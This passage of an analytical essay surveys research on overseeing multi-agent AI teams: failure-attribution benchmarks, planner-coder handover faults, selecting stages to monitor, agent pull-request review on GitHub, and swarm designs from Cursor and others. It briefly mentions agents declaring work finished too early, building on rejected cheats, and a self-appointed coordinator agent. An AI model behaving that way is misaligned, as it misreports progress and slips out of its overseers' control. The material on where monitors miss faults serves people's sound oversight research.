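In a planted-error experiment, the researchers decide where the mistake starts. To find where agents' own mistakes start, someone has to work backwards through the log of a failed run and identify the agent and the step that caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution.

### Naming the agent and the step

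Much of this work builds on two projects from 2025. The first is MAST, a taxonomy of failure types by Cemri and colleagues. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), it has 14 failure modes and covers more than 1,600 logs, in which coordination breakdowns and flaws in system design did as much harm as mistakes by individual models.

The second is Who&When, a benchmark for attributing failures. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 agent teams for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). The teams answered general questions, often with a web browser, rather than developing software.

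Three experts divided the logs among themselves and looked for the decisive error in each. An error is decisive if the run would have succeeded had a correct action replaced it. Everything before the error stays the same, and the later steps adjust to the correction. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

The experts judged this from the logs, so the benchmark's "correct" answers are careful opinions. The work took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run. At first they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They settled these by discussion, and each expert then checked another's labels.

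Zhang, Yin and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It named the right agent most often, in 53.5% of cases, when it read the whole log at once. It found the exact step most often, though in only 14.2% of cases, when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. On the longest logs, of around 100 steps, it almost never found the right step.

Methods for identifying the agent at fault were more reliable in total over many runs than on single runs. For one well-developed team, Magentic-One, the researchers had enough failed runs to count how often each agent was at fault. WebSurfer, the specialist agent that operates a browser, made decisive errors more often than any other agent, including the orchestrator. All three methods the researchers tried also identified WebSurfer most often, although they were frequently wrong about individual runs.

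This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that errors tend to begin in the core, at least in this team. WebSurfer had to handle unfamiliar websites, which was probably the hardest part of the work. The hardest part of a software team's work may be different, but there is no particular reason to expect that the orchestrator would be the one doing it.

### Attribution has improved, mostly on planted errors

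*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) links each step in the log to the earlier steps whose content it used, marks suspicious steps, and traces where each problem came from and what it affected. In one example, WebSurfer retrieved an accurate table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared it with a second ranking and overlooked a film in the table, so the team counted five shared films instead of six. The wrong number did not appear until step 19, but the method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

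With the model GLM-5.2, this approach named the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When logs and the exact step in 52.7%. With the simpler methods from 2025, the same model found the exact step in at most 31.5%, about twice GPT-4o's best result. The newer model and the new method therefore both contributed to the improvement.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) also follows the handovers through the logs instead of reading them chronologically. It starts with the agent that produced the final result, finds the agent that supplied its material, and traces how that material was produced. In four tests, this was two to three percentage points more accurate than the best competing method and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. A person investigating a failed run could save reading time in the same way.

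Other methods have much higher reported scores, but mainly on Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark with planted errors. Its creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed (*ReCast*, 2026), so the cause of each failure is known. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small text classifier to rank the steps in a log and tested it on both planted and natural failures.

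| Method | Benchmark | Errors | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2025 methods (Zhang, Yin and colleagues) | Who&When | Natural | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| DeFA | Who&When | Natural | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA | Who&When Pro, 300 text logs | Planted | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| RecordRoute | Who&When Pro, all text logs | Planted | | 90.9% |
| RecordRoute | TraceElephant | Natural | | 27.1% |

The difference between planted and natural errors explains only part of the fall from 90.9% to 27.1%. The TraceElephant logs are also longer, averaging about 27 entries compared with about six in Who&When Pro, so there are more wrong answers to choose from. Duan and colleagues also had 6,257 planted failures to work with but only 218 natural ones.

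But planted errors leave traces that natural ones lack. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined one of the systems in Who&When Pro, where the method of planting errors unintentionally cut off the agent's written reasoning after the faulty step. A rule that always picked the last step with reasoning found the faulty step 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these logs scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error.

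In another benchmark, a classifier that saw only one step at a time found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, which could read the preceding steps, found 48.1% of planted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. The results on natural errors matter more for an overseer.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied single agents in simulated customer service. They replayed 596 failures to find the first action after which success was impossible, and found such an action in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing. The convention is to label the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step scores very well without using anything else from the run. A check that the job is complete would catch these failures,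 whichever agent was supposed to finish it.

An overseer can currently expect the best methods to identify the right agent in about seven of ten natural failures and the exact step in about half. That is accurate enough to suggest where to start reading and to build up counts over many runs, but too unreliable to establish which agent caused a particular failure.

### Correct plans, wrong code

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*, studied failures in three software teams, each with a planning agent that turns a programming problem into a plan and a coding agent that turns the plan into code. They reworded problems that a team could solve, without changing their meaning, and gave them to the team again. For example, "Return the n-th Fibonacci number" might become "give back the n-th number in the Fibonacci sequence". A reworded problem counted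 as a failure only if the team got it wrong in all ten attempts.

Rewording reduced the number of solved problems by 8% to 83%, depending on the system, model and problem set. Two software developers then examined the plans and code from a random fifth of the more than 700 failures found this way. They agreed on categories in a pilot round and classified the remaining cases independently. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

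| What went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The plan was logically correct, but the code did not carry it out | 113 | 75.3% |
| The plan was wrong | 23 | 15.3% |
| The original problem was ambiguous | 14 | 9.3% |

In one case the problem was to "remove all duplicates" from a list, which here meant deleting every element that appeared more than once. The planner repeated the phrase without explaining it. The coder deleted the extra copies and kept one of each, as many programmers would have. Misunderstood concepts like this made up about a third of the 113 failures. Most of the rest involved edge cases, complicated logic, or conditions that the coder left out.

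The figure of three quarters is probably too high for failures in general, because the study used only problems that the system had already solved in their original wording. The system's planner could therefore usually find a workable approach, and problems that were too hard for it were left out. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, all of them old by now, and the stronger GPT-4o handled rewording better than GPT-3.5 did.

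Even so, the result affects what an overseer should look for in a plan. A reviewer who checks only whether each plan's logic is right might catch the 23 wrong plans but would approve the other 113. Asking whether the coder could read the plan in two ways gives the reviewer a chance of catching both kinds. Reading the plans is therefore worthwhile, but checking the handover also requires comparing the finished code with the plan.

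Lyu and colleagues tested both checks by adding a monitor agent between the planner and the coder. The monitor first expands the plan by defining its concepts, splitting up complicated steps and working through edge cases. After the coder finishes, the monitor compares the code with the expanded plan and can send it back once. The researchers also had each system try several wordings of the problem. Together, these changes solved 40% to 89% of the earlier failures.

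In the one system with results broken down by type of failure, the repairs solved 84% of the handover failures and 57% of the failures caused by wrong plans. In tests with GPT-3.5, comparing the code with the plan achieved about 40% of the full method's repairs on its own. Some of the overall success must come from the extra wordings, since a new wording can undo the change that caused the failure. But the results favour checking the handover both before the coder starts and after it finishes over inspecting the planner alone.

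These failures are also hard to attribute to a single agent. In the duplicates case, either a clearer plan or a different reading of it would have prevented the failure. One expert might blame the planner for being vague, while another might consider the plan correct and blame the coder. The same goes for the rounding disagreement in Destefanis and Aste's invoice chain. A failure log should therefore allow an entry for a pair of agents, because interface problems are hidden when it has room for only one name.

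Comparing teams with single agents is another way to estimate how much handovers hurt performance, because a single agent has none. In CooperBench, a benchmark from January 2026, agents did worse together than alone. Mediratta and colleagues found the same with clashing requests.

### What the team's layout adds

If failures often involve handovers, knowing which handovers a team has should help. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, tested whether different layouts, or topologies, tend to fail in different ways. They compared how often each failure mode occurred under each layout in 851 natural logs with MAST labels. The differences were far too large to be due to chance.

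The researchers distinguish four layouts. A layered team is roughly a pipeline, a centralized team has an orchestrator, a decentralized team consists of peers, and in a team with a shared message pool everybody reads and writes in one place. The last column of the table shows the share of logs whose layout their software could work out from the messages. It comes from a separate set of 408 logs in which the researchers varied only the layout.

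| Layout | Failures that were unusually common | Layout correctly recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Layered | Agents withheld information or ignored what they received | 87.3% |
| Centralized | Faulty verification, as the hub's standard drifted away from the workers' | 89.2% |
| Decentralized | Agents left their roles or waited for one another | 72.5% |
| Shared message pool | Agents violated the specification, contradicted themselves or did something other than they had reasoned | 56.9% |

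The natural logs included no decentralized teams, so that row relies on the researchers' other logs, many of which contain planted faults.

In one example, a team with a shared message pool was building a file-transfer tool. The reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them. Each of the last few messages made sense as a reply to the one before, so the mistake is visible only to someone who compares the tests with the original request.

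Liu and colleagues then gave this knowledge to an AI judge that labels failures by MAST mode. Along with the log, the judge received the team's layout, how often each failure mode occurs under that layout, and a short description of how such teams typically fail. The researchers scored the labels with macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1. For each failure mode, the score combines the share of the judge's labels that were right with the share of real cases it found, and then averages the results over the 14 modes.

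| Judge | Logs | Score without layout | Score with layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-mini | Natural | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| gpt-5.4 | Natural | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| gpt-mini | Planted faults | 0.304 | 0.321 |
| gpt-5.4 | Planted faults | 0.320 | 0.356 |

On natural logs, the layout doubled the weaker model's score and brought it close to the stronger model's. The researchers estimate that for 1,000 logs from a team with a fixed layout, the cheaper model would cost about 6% as much as the stronger one. They report the score gains only for all layouts combined, so it is unclear which kind of team benefits most.

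I would be cautious about the largest gain, because in the natural logs each layout belonged to a single product.

All the layered teams used ChatDev, the centralized ones used Magentic, and those with a message pool used MetaGPT, so the frequencies that helped the judge may reflect these three products as much as their layouts. With planted faults in other software, gpt-mini's gain fell from 0.177 to 0.017.

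Verification failures were unusually common in the logs from centralized teams, while in the Magentic-One logs in Who&When, a worker made the largest number of decisive errors. These findings are compatible if a worker makes the first mistake and the orchestrator then accepts it. An overseer could therefore compare what the orchestrator accepts with the original request, which takes much less time than reading everything the orchestrator writes.

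### Choosing a few stages to measure

An overseer who cannot record and examine every output has to choose which ones to check. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from manufacturing, where engineers choose the stations on a production line at which to measure a part. A defect introduced at one station changes the part's dimensions at later ones, so well-placed measurements can show where the defect arose.

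1. **Divide the run into stages.** An orchestrator's request for facts and the worker's reply might form one stage, writing the code another, and the final answer a third.
2. **Turn each stage's output into numbers.** For tool use, these can be simple counts, such as the number of failed calls. For text, the researchers use a language model's numerical representation, compressed to a few dimensions.
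3. **Learn what normal runs look like.** From runs without faults, the software estimates how the state of one stage depends on the stage before it and on new input.
4. **Work out the pattern each error would leave.** An error at an early stage can affect every later output, while an error at a late stage cannot affect earlier ones.
5. **Choose the stages that best separate these patterns,** up to a fixed number.

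The third step uses the equation

xₖ = Fxₖ₋₁ + Buₖ + Hzₖ + noise.

Here xₖ is the state at stage *k*, uₖ is the new input, and zₖ is an error that enters at that stage, which is zero in a normal run. F determines how much of the previous state carries over, B determines how the input affects the state, and H determines how an error affects it. Each measurement is Cxₖ plus noise, where C determines which parts of the state are visible. If F and C are the same at every stage, an error z at stage *k* changes the measurement *m* stages later by CFᵐHz.

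To choose the stages, the software adds up the information from each candidate and looks for the combination with the largest determinant, a number close to zero when the measurements cannot tell two errors apart. An invented example shows why this differs from choosing the outputs that errors change most. Suppose a team retrieves facts, writes code, and then gives an answer. The table shows the effect of two possible errors on each output, in units of normal variation.

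| Output | Effect of a retrieval error | Effect of a coding error |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved facts | 1 | 0 |
| Code | 1 | 1 |
| Final answer | 1 | 1 |

An output with effects *a* and *b* contributes a two-by-two table with a² and b² on the diagonal and ab in the other two places. Adding the tables for the code and the final answer gives 2 in every place, so the determinant is 2 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 0. Both errors affect these two outputs in the same way, so measuring them would show that something was wrong but not which error caused it. Adding the tables for the retrieved facts and the code gives 2 and 1 on the diagonal and 1 in the other two places, so the determinant is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. If only two outputs could be measured, the method would choose the facts and either of the others.

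In Magentic-One, measuring 10% of the stages gave the same accuracy as measuring all of them. In BFCL, a set of tasks in which one agent makes a chain of tool calls, measuring more stages improved accuracy. Many outputs in Magentic-One apparently contain the same information, while those in BFCL overlap less.

The result for Magentic-One is modest. Even with every stage measured, the method found the exact source in only 39.3% of failures, compared with 31.5% when GPT-5.5 read the whole log and 13.6% for random guesses. The test included just 54 failures. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compare their choice of stages with full measurement, which leaves open whether simpler placements would do as well. If the outputs overlap so much, a random tenth of the stages, or every tenth stage, might be nearly as good. A company could test this on its own logs before adopting the more complicated method.

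Two other results are relevant to whether to monitor the core. The researchers hid one type of agent's outputs at a time and measured how the accuracy of fault attribution changed. In Magentic-One, hiding WebSurfer's outputs reduced accuracy the most. The orchestrator sends an instruction before each worker's reply in these logs, so it acts at least as often as WebSurfer. If the same holds in Who&When, WebSurfer's larger number of decisive errors cannot be due to having more turns. In another system, hiding the outputs of two of the five agents made attribution more accurate, so extra monitoring can make faults harder to attribute.

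The researchers also estimated how strongly the input to each stage affected the final result. Failures did not necessarily begin in the stages with the most influence.

The method searches for measurements that distinguish between errors. It does not account for how common or harmful each error is, or how long each output takes to check, so an overseer has to consider these separately.

### Hub or interface: a worked example

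The value rule from the beginning can combine them. Suppose 20 of a team's 100 runs failed, and post-mortems trace 15 of the failures to one interface, two to the hub and three to other places. The chance of a fault per run is then 0.15 at the interface and 0.02 at the hub. Dividing by all runs matters because studies of failed runs give only each place's share of the failures.

The remaining numbers are also invented. A missed fault at the hub wastes ten hours, and one at the interface wastes two. Each check catches 80% of faults, but the hub check takes four hours and the interface check takes one.

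| Place | Chance of a fault | Harm if missed | Chance of catching it | Cost of checking | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.02 | 10 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Interface | 0.15 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.24 |

An hour spent checking the interface saves six times as much time as an hour spent checking the hub. Both checks save less than an hour per hour spent, so neither is worth doing on every run at its current length. If the overseer can make the checks quicker or limit them to riskier runs, the interface is the better place to start.

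The value of checking the hub is twice its chance of a fault (10 × 0.8 ÷ 4 = 2). The hub becomes the better place to check once that chance exceeds 0.12. If 20 of 100 runs fail, the hub would have to cause more than 12 of those failures, or over 60%, to reach that point.

Greater harm from hub faults would be unlikely, on its own, to make the hub a better place to check than the interface. A missed fault at the hub would have to waste more than 60 hours, which is 30 times the harm of one at the interface. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, errors planted at the hub spread six to ten times as far as those planted at a worker. Shorter checks are a more realistic way to favor the hub. If the overseer read only the orchestrator's plan and its final acceptance, and still caught 80% of the faults, the hub would be the better place to check as long as each check took less than 40 minutes.

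The ranking can stay the same despite some mistakes in attribution. Suppose the post-mortems wrongly blamed the hub for four of the interface's 15 faults, which is about the error rate of the best current method. The estimated chances would be 0.06 for the hub and 0.11 for the interface, and the values would be 0.12 and 0.18. The interface would still come first, though by a much smaller margin. When the two values are this close, an overseer should have a person reread the disputed logs before moving the checkpoint.

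## Deployed agents: who writes, who merges and who reviews

In many projects, an agent opens a pull request and someone decides whether to merge its work into the shared code. GitHub keeps a public record of these decisions, so researchers can see whether a project's core developers make them.

### Core developers delegate less

In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 9,427 closed pull requests by Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex. They scored each developer by the share of a project's pull requests the developer had written or reviewed, and classed roughly the top fifth as core. Reviews count because experienced developers often write less code once they start coordinating others. The sample has 390 core and 1,311 peripheral developers, all of whom had opened a pull request before these agents arrived in 2025.

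| | Core | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pull requests per developer, average | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| Share accepted | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| Share of accepted ones merged into the main branch | 85.8% | 77.8% |
| Share of accepted ones the developer changed first | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Merged after every automated check passed | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Merged with no automated check | 11.2% | 19.1% |

Core developers made up 23% of the sample but accounted for 15% of the agent pull requests. The median developer in both the core and peripheral groups had two, but a few peripheral developers used agents heavily, which raised their group's average. On the main branch, the version everyone builds on, peripheral developers' agent changes outnumbered core developers' by about five to one.

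Core developers focused on giving agents tests and documentation, which made up 43% of their accepted pull requests. Peripheral developers spread the work almost evenly over bug fixes, new features, documentation and tests. Giving agents tests to write is less cautious than it looks, because a test determines which later changes are accepted, and a bad one can do harm for a long time.

### The person who asks usually merges

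For their analysis of automated checks, Cynthia and colleagues kept only the pull requests that the same developer had assigned to an agent and merged. These made up 6,337 of the 6,819 accepted pull requests (93%). Someone else may have approved some of these before they were merged, but only 22% of accepted pull requests had any review comments. Where there were comments, core developers wrote somewhat more of them and more often proposed a different solution.

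Cynthia and colleagues' figures support the claim that core developers are more careful with the agents they direct themselves. They don't support the paper's broader conclusion that core developers remain the "quality gatekeepers", because most agent code never had to pass through the core. By the rates in the table, peripheral developers merged about 1,000 changes with no automated check, and core developers about 110. An overseer who audited only the core would miss nine in ten of these merges. A rule that blocks any merge without a check would apply to all of them, and no one would need to identify the core developers.

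The difference in checking may come from the projects, though, rather than from developers' habits. The 1,701 developers came from 1,391 projects and each worked in only one, so at least 1,081 projects contributed a single developer, and the comparison is mostly between projects. If a project never set up automated checks, its developers will merge without them however careful they are. The pass rates are also hard to interpret, because the reported outcomes (passed, failed and no check) add up to only about 80% in each group. The researchers did not follow the code after the merge, so nobody knows which group let more faults through.

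### Security changes get a longer look, if they are long

Security changes are an obvious place for closer review. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, searched 33,596 agent pull requests for words such as "password" and "vulnerability", then read the 2,598 matches. They found 1,293 whose main purpose was to prevent, detect or fix a security problem.

People merged 61.5% of the closed security pull requests and 77.3% of the others. They also wrote more than twice as many comments on the security changes. The median security pull request stayed open for almost four hours, compared with under seven minutes for the rest. Some developers may have read a change before the agent opened the pull request, but seven minutes leaves little time for anyone else to review it.

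Much of the difference comes from the size of the pull requests. Siddiq and colleagues divided them into three groups by description length, which is a rough measure of size but the only one available for every pull request.

| Description | Security changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |

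Three quarters of the security changes were in the longest group. If the other changes had the same mix of lengths, people would have merged about 66% of them, so length accounts for roughly 11 percentage points of the 16-point gap between the merge rates of 61.5% and 77.3%.

For comparison, the researchers also examined 634 security pull requests written by people in some of the same projects. Developers merged 79.2% of these and 83.5% of people's other changes. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers are especially wary of agents' security work, because the gap between security and other changes is 16 points for agents and only 4 for people. But adjusting for length reduces the agents' gap to about 5 points. The human figures are not adjusted for length, so the extra wariness could be small or absent.

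What worries me less is the long security change, which people do examine; short ones closed within minutes, whether or not they concerned security.

A one-line change to a login rule can do as much damage as a rewrite, so an extra check on short changes to security-sensitive files would fill a gap in current reviews.

Predicting which security changes reviewers will reject is a less useful guide. The model that caught the most rejected changes used titles and descriptions. It caught 85% of them, but it flagged about 63% of all the security pull requests in the test. A rejection also doesn't prove that the code was faulty.

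One project supplied 8,913 of the 33,596 pull requests and 22 projects supplied half, so the seven-minute median may partly reflect how these few projects handle agent work in bulk. The Gini coefficient of 0.83 that Siddiq and colleagues report measures inequality between projects, so it is not evidence of a core among agents.

### Public records show products, not teams

The security study drew on *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a collection of 932,791 agent pull requests. The collection and the data on core developers both end in August 2025, before much of the current use of large agent teams. *AIDev* identifies the product behind each pull request and the developer involved, but a change would be labelled "Claude Code" whether it came from one agent or from an orchestrator with ten workers.

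Counts of agent work on GitHub miss some of it. Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents there, treats its count for Cursor as a minimum because changes that developers make with the agent in Cursor's editor appear under the developers' names. The main sources on how agent teams work internally are the companies that build them.

### Cursor's single gate

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes what Cursor tried after its team of equal peers failed. In the first version with a planner, workers and a judge, a lead agent called the executor assigned the tasks, and the slowest worker held everyone up. Cursor then removed the judge and had the executor do the planning too. The executor had to explore the code, plan, assign tasks, review, merge and decide when to stop. It began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself and declare the project finished too early. Lin thinks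 this happened because it had too many jobs at once.

In the design that worked, a root planner divides the project and hands large parts to subplanners, which can divide them again. Each worker changes its own copy of the code and sends a single report to the planner that requested the task, and no planner reads everything. The report covers what the worker did, any concerns and any departures from the plan.

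Cursor had also used an integrator, an agent that checked the quality of all the workers' changes and merged them. Cursor removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits, or saved sets of changes, per hour, which would give a single integrator 3.6 seconds for each. If each commit took one minute, Cursor would need 17 integrators to keep up.

Requiring every commit to be free of errors caused a similar jam. One small mistake could stop the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and overwrote one another's repairs. Cursor chose to tolerate a small, steady number of errors, and Lin suggests having an agent repair a snapshot of the code before each release. A final check makes sense at that point, but until then other agents can build on the faulty code, as Vaid's agents did with rejected cheats.

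The browser that Cursor built this way was a demonstration. Fortune (2026) judged that such swarms were not ready for business use, citing bugs, unfinished work, cost and security.

### Some of the gate came back

In his first account, Lin wrote that workers could handle conflicting changes themselves, which made the integrator unnecessary. His later *Agent swarms and the new model economics* reports that workers instead tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. Cursor has since brought back central judgement, but for particular problems instead of every change. It sends each conflict to a neutral agent and uses several reviewers that see different things, such as a worker's full transcript, its output alone or only the codebase.

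Cursor compared its old and new systems by having each rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. With the same models, the new system passed 73% to 85% of a hidden test suite after four hours, and the old one passed 11% to 77%. This is the closest to a controlled comparison in the builders' accounts, but Cursor had changed the version control, planning rules, conflict handling and reviews all at once. Lin suspects that the reviews contributed a lot, though no run isolates their effect.

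The conflicts were a good guide to where the trouble was. In one run of the old system, agents produced more than 70,000 conflicts, including 7,771 in one file that 1,173 agents had touched. In the corresponding run of the new system, the worst file had 47 conflicts. Workers can now flag a file that has grown too large, and the system blocks further commits to it until another agent has split it up. As in Meneely's studies of human projects, a list of crowded files would have been useful to an overseer, and making one doesn't require ranking the agents.

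Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and over 90% in most. Measured by volume, workers would be the core of this team, although the planners made the decisions that everyone else followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents. It found that one self-appointed coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, but 9 of 30 sampled agents had received work traceable to it. Planners' small share of the tokens helps oversight, since someone could read all the plans in a fraction of the time needed to read the work.

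### Tests instead of an inspector

Carlini's 16 agents had no orchestrator, and no agent approved the others' work. Most of the checking came from tests. Carlini argues that the tests have to be nearly perfect, because otherwise agents will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic tests that blocked commits that broke existing code.

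This seems to contradict Cursor's experience with strict commits. Part of the difference is probably scale, since 16 agents produce a much shorter queue than several hundred. The requirement was also narrower, because a change could be incomplete as long as it broke nothing new. Agents can also test their own copies of the code in parallel, while a single integrator has to read changes one at a time.

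A test of the whole product had a different weakness. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's fixes. The failure told them that something was wrong but not where the other faults lay. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler:

1. The test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler.
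2. If the kernel worked, the fault lay outside that selection.
3. If it failed, the test moved some of the selected files back to GCC and tried again, which narrowed the search.

Different agents could then work on different bugs. But some pairs of files failed together even though each file worked on its own. These failures are the compiler's equivalent of interface faults, and Carlini needed a further search to find the pairs that caused them.

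Carlini remained uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never verified, since passing tests make it easy to assume the job is done. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner thinks design and stewardship matter more once agents do the implementation, and tests are a poor substitute for either.

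OpenAI went further in removing approval steps. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team of three engineers, later seven, whose agents wrote a product of about a million lines in five months. Other agents reviewed most of the roughly 1,500 pull requests, and human review was optional. People's capacity to test the product had become the bottleneck. Instead of requiring human review, the team set strict rules at the boundaries between parts of the program. Code has to validate the form of data from outside, and automatic checks reject forbidden dependencies between layers. Within a part, agents can write code as they like.

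Lopopolo justifies the lack of blocking gates by saying that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", and adds that the approach would be irresponsible in a project with little output. But some faults, such as a leak of customer data, are hard to correct however much the agents produce.

Cursor, Anthropic and OpenAI all sell the kind of agents they describe, and none of them reports a trial that changed only the position of a check. Their accounts are good evidence that a central gate can become a bottleneck. But they don't include the number of faults that Cursor's integrator caught before Cursor removed it, so any harm from removing it is unknown.

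### What official guidance recommends

The Australian government commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. The report recommends checks at the handoffs between agents when one organisation controls the whole team. It says agents should pass information in named fields instead of free text, so that software can detect a missing entry.

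In their example, a travel assistant asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney. When the request is a sentence of plain text, the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books business class from the wrong airport. It stops and asks for the missing details if the request is a form with empty fields for the departure airport and cabin class.

Such a form only catches the omissions its designer thought of. In Destefanis and Aste's invoice chain, a field called "tax" would have accepted a rounded or an unrounded amount. A second field stating whether the amount was rounded would have exposed the disagreement, but someone would have had to foresee the need for it. Cursor's free-form reports let a worker mention a problem that nobody anticipated. A form with required fields and room for notes would combine the two approaches. Reid and colleagues also recommend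 logging what the receiving agent inferred from a message, which would help an investigator find where a wrong assumption began.

Two of the risks Reid and colleagues list suggest further checkpoints. One is that each agent's work may pass its own check while nobody compares the team's final output with what the user asked for. The other is a flawed first plan. They cite Barrak's study of teams with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a bad initial plan was the strongest single predictor of failure and later agents corrected few of the earlier mistakes.

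That result can be consistent with Lyu and colleagues' finding that most of the failures they examined followed a correct plan. If bad plans are rare, most failures will begin elsewhere, even if a bad plan makes failure very likely. Reviewing the first plan also takes less human effort than reviewing handoffs. A person can read the plan once, before hundreds of workers act on it, while handoffs occur throughout the run. Handoffs need an automatic check, because sending every one to a human would recreate the queue that Cursor removed.

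## What messages reveal about attitudes, in people and in agents

Counts of messages and changes show who is busy in a team, but a manager may also want to know who is overconfident, fed up or no longer cooperating. Researchers who studied human core developers tried to infer such attitudes from the developers' messages. An attitude in these studies is a disposition, such as confidence, team focus or negativity, inferred from a person's wording. If this also worked for agents, an overseer could spot a troublesome agent by its tone before its code failed.

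### Counting words in the Jazz messages

Licorish and MacDonell used a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which sorts a text's words into categories using a dictionary. For example, "we" and "us" indicate team focus, "definitely" and "always" indicate certainty, and "hate" and "sorry" indicate negative emotion. A text's score for a category is the percentage of its words in that category.

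In their example, a developer writes that the team aims to have all the patches ready by the end of the release, to give itself some space for the next one, and that "we are extremely confident" that similar bugs will not appear in the future. Three of the message's 39 words ("we" twice and "us" once) indicate team focus, so its score is 3 ÷ 39, or 7.7%.

LIWC scores each word separately, without regard to the sentence around it. "All", "extremely" and "confident" give the message the same score for certainty. "Some" and "appear" count as tentative, although "some" refers only to an amount of space and "appear" is part of a confident prediction that bugs will not appear.

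Licorish and MacDonell applied 13 categories to the 2,565 messages from the Jazz core, the two busiest communicators in each of ten teams. They divided each project into four equal periods. The table gives the average scores for five of the categories.

| Words | Start | Second period | Third period | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" | 6.8% | 7.6% | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| "We", "us", "our" | 2.9% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
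| Work | 11.8% | 11.0% | 14.0% | 13.5% |
| Social | 14.8% | 12.9% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Negative emotion | 3.1% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.8% |

The figures give little support to Licorish and MacDonell's advice that managers watch for core members becoming negative and self-focused towards the end of a project. None of the changes over time was statistically significant. The researchers treat "I" words as a sign of self-focus and "we" words as a sign of team focus, but both peaked in the last period. The median score for "we" words was slightly lower at the end than at the start, so a few teams must have produced the rise in the average.

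According to the paper's abstract, attitudes were linked to core members' involvement in development. But the correlations with task changes were weak: −0.21 for "we" words, 0.13 for insight words such as "think" and "consider", and −0.13 for words such as "should" and "prefer". None of these was significant, and the researchers saw no association for negative emotion. Insight words correlated strongly with sharing information (0.71), but this was the only significant result among 16 such correlations, each based on 12 data points. When coders read the messages and classified each sentence by its purpose, the numbers of answers and pieces of information followed core members' task changes much more closely than any attitude score based on word counts.

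Licorish and MacDonell (2013) found that core members used fewer "I", "we", insight, tentative and certainty words than everyone else, and more "you" and work words. These differences were statistically significant, but in a sample of over 5,500 messages even tiny differences can be. The largest difference was in tentative words. Based on the published ranks, a random core message would have a higher share of them than a random message from someone else about 47% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

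The subject of the messages may explain some of the difference. LIWC's work category includes "program", and its achievement category includes "resolve" and "solve". Core members resolved most of the work items, so they had reason to use these words whatever their attitude.

Some evidence suggests that people's wording changes when their situation does. According to Licorish and MacDonell, Rigby and Hassan found that the two most active Apache developers wrote more negatively, and with less positive emotion, after they had signalled that they would leave. The change therefore came too late to serve as an early warning.

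### How well word counts work on software text

LIWC normally recognises about 86% of the words in a conversation, but it recognised only 66% in the Jazz messages. Licorish and MacDonell checked a sample and found that many of the unrecognised words were technical terms and references to other work items, which they did not consider a problem. A more serious risk is that a tool recognises a word but assigns it the wrong meaning.

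*On Negative Results when using Sentiment Analysis Tools for Software Engineering Research* (Jongeling, Sarkar and colleagues) tested four tools that label a text as positive, neutral or negative. The test used 262 developer comments that human readers had labelled consistently. The tools agreed poorly with the human labels (kappa between 0.20 and 0.33) and even less with one another (kappa between −0.14 and 0.25).

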